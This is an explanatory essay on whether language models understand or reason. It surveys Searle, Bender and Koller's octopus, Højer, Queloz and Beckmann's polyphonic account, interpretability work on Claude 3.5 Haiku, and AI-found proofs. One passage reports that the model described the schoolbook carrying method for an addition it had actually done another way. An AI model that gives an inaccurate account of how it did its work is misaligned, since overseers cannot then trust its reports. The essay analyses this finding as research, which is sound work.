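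Critics reply that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the person in it doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and leave the room, and still wouldn't know what any of the words meant. The dispute continues, but a model's test scores don't count for or against Searle's argument, because he stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. Someone who accepts the argument still can't tell from it whether a model's next answer will be right.

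The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a version in 2020 that does make predictions. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of them. It manages small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and can't connect the words to anything, so it has no useful reply.

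Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which weakens the prediction. Defenders of the argument can answer that the models have read thousands of accounts of both, while the octopus had only chatter. Many models have also trained on more than text, including images and feedback about their answers. The argument is most persuasive about things people rarely write down. Limited to such things, it becomes a testable claim about which questions models will get wrong.

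*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) makes a more technical argument. If a language model were perfectly logical, rewording a text without changing its logic would leave the probabilities for what comes next unchanged, and a conclusion that follows from the text would get a probability of 1. Højer measures departures from this ideal with ε, the largest change that such a rewording can cause, and δ, the most by which the probability of a valid conclusion can fall short of 1. Training pushes the model to match its data, which doesn't force either number to zero. Højer concludes that the models perform statistical inference and that this shouldn't be called "reasoning".

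The premise is correct and explains why logical consistency is never guaranteed, but the conclusion doesn't follow so easily. Højer's formal description, a *Markov process* in which the next state depends only on the current one, fits any machine with a finite memory, including a program that checks proofs and never makes a logical error. Because the description fits both that program and a language model, we can't use it to tell which of them reasons. In practice, ε and δ measure how consistent a model is, which the tests with reworded questions are also meant to measure.

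### The case for ordinary understanding

The opposite view is that language models understand in the same sense that people do. The strongest argument for it is that we have no direct access to other people's understanding either. We judge it by what they say and do, and many language models now meet the standards we apply to each other. René Descartes thought that fitting words to endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) write in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that language models are among the first machines to break the old link between fluent language and thought. One could equally say that the machines have passed Descartes's test, and that people who reject the result are changing the test afterwards.

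One worry is that people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA with empathy and insight, though the chatbot mostly turned their own statements into questions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answer that this impression soon disappears in a conversation with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a consistent model might only be producing a more convincing illusion.

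Taken alone, the second problem would count against people too. A more specific difficulty is that we use the ordinary notion of understanding to predict what someone can do. For example, we expect people who can explain a rule to be able to use it, but models have often explained rules they could not use. Defenders of applying the ordinary notion to models can reply that people have gaps too, and that the strongest recent models have closed some of the known ones. But as long as these predictions are less reliable for models, saying that a model understands "in the ordinary sense" will lead listeners to expect abilities it may not have.

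### Judging models by results alone

A third group would drop the question of whether models understand, because they think it doesn't matter how a model gets the right answers if it gets them often enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. By the same standard, a hospital should measure how often a model is right on cases like those the hospital treats and compare that with the alternatives, and deciding whether the model understands would not change either result.

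This view has also worked well in the disputes above. Researchers resolved much of the argument over Apple's puzzles by checking whether the puzzles had solutions and rerunning the tests, without first agreeing on what reasoning is. The view is less helpful when there are no more results to go on.

### Many mechanisms of uneven quality

Queloz and Beckmann call people who hold this third view "indifferentists". Their own account starts from what researchers have found inside models. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used only the final digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

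When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry, and then add the tens. But the model hadn't used that method. It had presumably learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, and learned to add in some other way. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it did, even when the answer is correct and the method it describes works.

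Queloz and Beckmann describe such systems as *polyphonic*, a term from music for several independent voices sounding at once. They compare them to a jury whose members change every day. Each new group reads the notes on the table and adds its own, some expert and some careless, and on the last day the jury has to return a single verdict. In a language model, the groups are successive layers of the network, and the notes are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Whether the verdict is good or bad, some jurors may have reasoned well and others badly.

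They call the good part *sound circuitry*, meaning mechanisms whose workings match the structure of the subject closely enough to give correct answers over a stated range of cases. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. The circuitry can differ from case to case, and it can consist of parts that would be inadequate alone, like the rough estimate and the last digit.

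The account distinguishes several failures that look the same from outside. The table gives Queloz and Beckmann's examples and the remedies they suggest.

| What goes wrong | Example | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has no sound circuitry for the task | A review classifier that relies on actors' names | More pretraining |
| It has the circuitry but doesn't activate it | Arithmetic shortcuts that respond only to numbers in a certain range | Post-training |
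| It activates the circuitry but applies it wrongly | The taxi model that loses its place on a good map | Post-training |
| Other mechanisms outweigh it | A valid argument that the model rejects because its premises are absurd | Post-training |
| The model has too little room to work | A hard problem that it must answer without written steps | More reasoning before the answer |

The fourth row comes from experiments with arguments such as "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions." This is valid if there are any apples, and researchers found a circuit that identified it as valid from its form, but mechanisms that respond to content overrode that circuit. In a similar study on matching brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. This is a clear case of competence without performance, which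 no test score could have revealed.

On this view, GPT-4o's bad rhyme doesn't prove that there is no understanding behind its output, because something in the model handled rhyme well enough to catch the mistake. But the same behaviour would fit several rows of the table, and nobody can tell which is right without looking inside the model.

### Whether a track record is enough

Queloz and Beckmann argue against judging a model by its results, using the example of the doctor with the unusual case. She can't tell which earlier cases resemble it, so she needs something that stays the same between the old cases and the new one, and the only candidate is the process inside the model. Queloz and Beckmann add that a model can score 95% while relying heavily on shortcuts.

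If she tries to describe that process without mentioning understanding, she could say that the model is matching patterns. But then she has to separate patterns that follow the causes of the disease from patterns in the wording of case reports. A complete mathematical description won't help her do this, because the same kind of description fits a good diagnosis and an absurd one. Once she has sorted the patterns and decided to trust only the first kind, she is treating the model the way people treat someone who understands rather than parrots. Queloz and Beckmann call this the *reintroduction argument*, because she has brought back the notion she tried to avoid under another name.

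The first step works if the track record is a single benchmark score, but a track record can contain much more. Zhou and colleagues built a predictor from 18 ratings of each question, without using any information from inside the model, and it did well above chance on benchmarks that weren't used to build it. An indifferentist can also ask why the doctor should trust evidence from inside the model. If a certain kind of circuit is a reason to expect correct answers, that must be partly because models with such circuits have answered correctly before. Evidence about circuits would then be part of the track record.

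Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a known mechanism supports predictions far beyond the cases anyone has checked, just as an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge that nobody has built. This is a good answer for modular addition (addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock), because researchers have worked out the whole procedure in a small network. They have no comparable account of how models make medical diagnoses.

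An inspector can call a model's circuitry sound only after comparing it with the real structure of the subject. In the doctor's case, a specialist could do this in advance if the disease is rare but known. But if nobody yet knows what is wrong with the patient, the inspector doesn't know which part of the model to check, and so faces much the same problem as the doctor.

The indifferentist's best reply, though, is to accept the distinction without calling it understanding. Engineers distinguish formulas that hold outside the measured range from those that only fit the measurements, and they don't think the better formula understands anything. Queloz and Beckmann would say that this distinction is what they mean by understanding, so the two sides would disagree about little except vocabulary. Both want to know what will carry over to a new case. The argument gives a good reason to look for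 that inside the model when its past answers provide little evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet find it there.

### What inspection can establish

The finding most relevant to the doctor comes from the same work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Its top answer was visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name.

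The model might have linked the words in the prompt directly to "visual disturbances", or it might have identified the disease first. To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's calculations with units that are easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced which units activated which. They found that the model had used the disease to choose the symptom. Units that stood for pre-eclampsia connected the prompt to the answer, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts.

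This is better evidence than any explanation the model could have generated, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its answer changed as predicted. But it covers only one prompt. The tracing is also approximate, and whatever the second network can't reproduce ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret.

Showing that a model lacks a sound method is even harder. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a particular task alone, discouraging the reuse of connections each time, and found several circuits with little overlap. If one known circuit is inactive in a new case, another may be doing the task properly, so a monitor that tracks only the first could raise a false alarm.

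Models much larger than these are too complex to reverse-engineer in full. Queloz and Beckmann treat the results from small models as proof of what the design makes possible, and they cite research suggesting that larger models generalise better, if anything. It's reasonable to expect large models to contain sound circuitry for many tasks, but a user can't infer from this that a particular model has it for a particular task, or that it will produce the next answer. For now, inspection can sometimes explain how a model reached an answer and expose a shortcut that a test missed, but it can't show that a large model is reliable across a whole field such as medicine.

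Venhoff and colleagues, whom Queloz and Beckmann cite, compared a reasoning model with a base model to find out what reasoning training adds. They found that the reasoning model's written steps consist of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and going back, and that the base model could already make these moves. A simple program that chose the next move and nudged the base model towards it closed most of the gap between the two models. Much of the base model's weakness at reasoning therefore came from not using its existing abilities at the right time.

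### Mathematical proofs and easy questions

Apple's "accuracy collapse" seems odd given what models have since done in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts it with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with a famous open problem that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved in one shot in May 2026. AI systems have also produced proofs this year that a computer checked step by step. Such a checker accepts a proof only if every line follows from the axioms and earlier lines, so it rejects a proof with a gap, however well written.

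These proofs are strong evidence of competence. A model can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved, and a long proof is very unlikely to be correct by luck. The best models of 2026 can do logical reasoning as Mirzadeh and colleagues defined it in 2024, which is using logical steps to reach a novel goal.

Yet on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, the best model still gave a wrong answer about one time in 45. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A system needs only one successful attempt to find a proof, since a checker can discard the failures. If it had a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof on each independent try, it would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once in a thousand tries. This is pass@k with a very large k. The strictest score on the easy questions is pass^k, which counts every failure. Repeated tries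 are a less likely explanation for the problem solved in one shot, although the public mostly hears about the problems that models solve rather than their failed attempts.

Most of the errors on easy questions also involve pictures, so they aren't evidence against a model's ability to prove theorems. A person who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but a model's proofs don't show that it can read a picture reliably. Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure it.

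The proofs do not settle the philosophical dispute. Searle's followers can argue that a formal proof is the purest case of manipulating symbols by rule, and that the proof checker never makes a mistake yet obviously understands nothing. This is a fair point, but finding a proof is far harder than checking one because it requires choosing among a vast number of permitted steps. The proofs are the best evidence for people who credit models with ordinary understanding, though these people still have the most trouble explaining the errors on easy questions.

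For indifferentists, computer-checked proofs are the ideal case. The checker guarantees the result, so nobody needs to trust the model or wonder what it understands. Few other subjects have such a checker, and in medicine, for example, no program can confirm a diagnosis line by line.

The polyphonic account fits both the proofs and the mistakes, perhaps too easily, since it would fit equally well if models counted perfectly and couldn't prove anything. It gives a reason to expect uneven results, but it doesn't predict which answers will be wrong until someone has examined the mechanisms for a given task.
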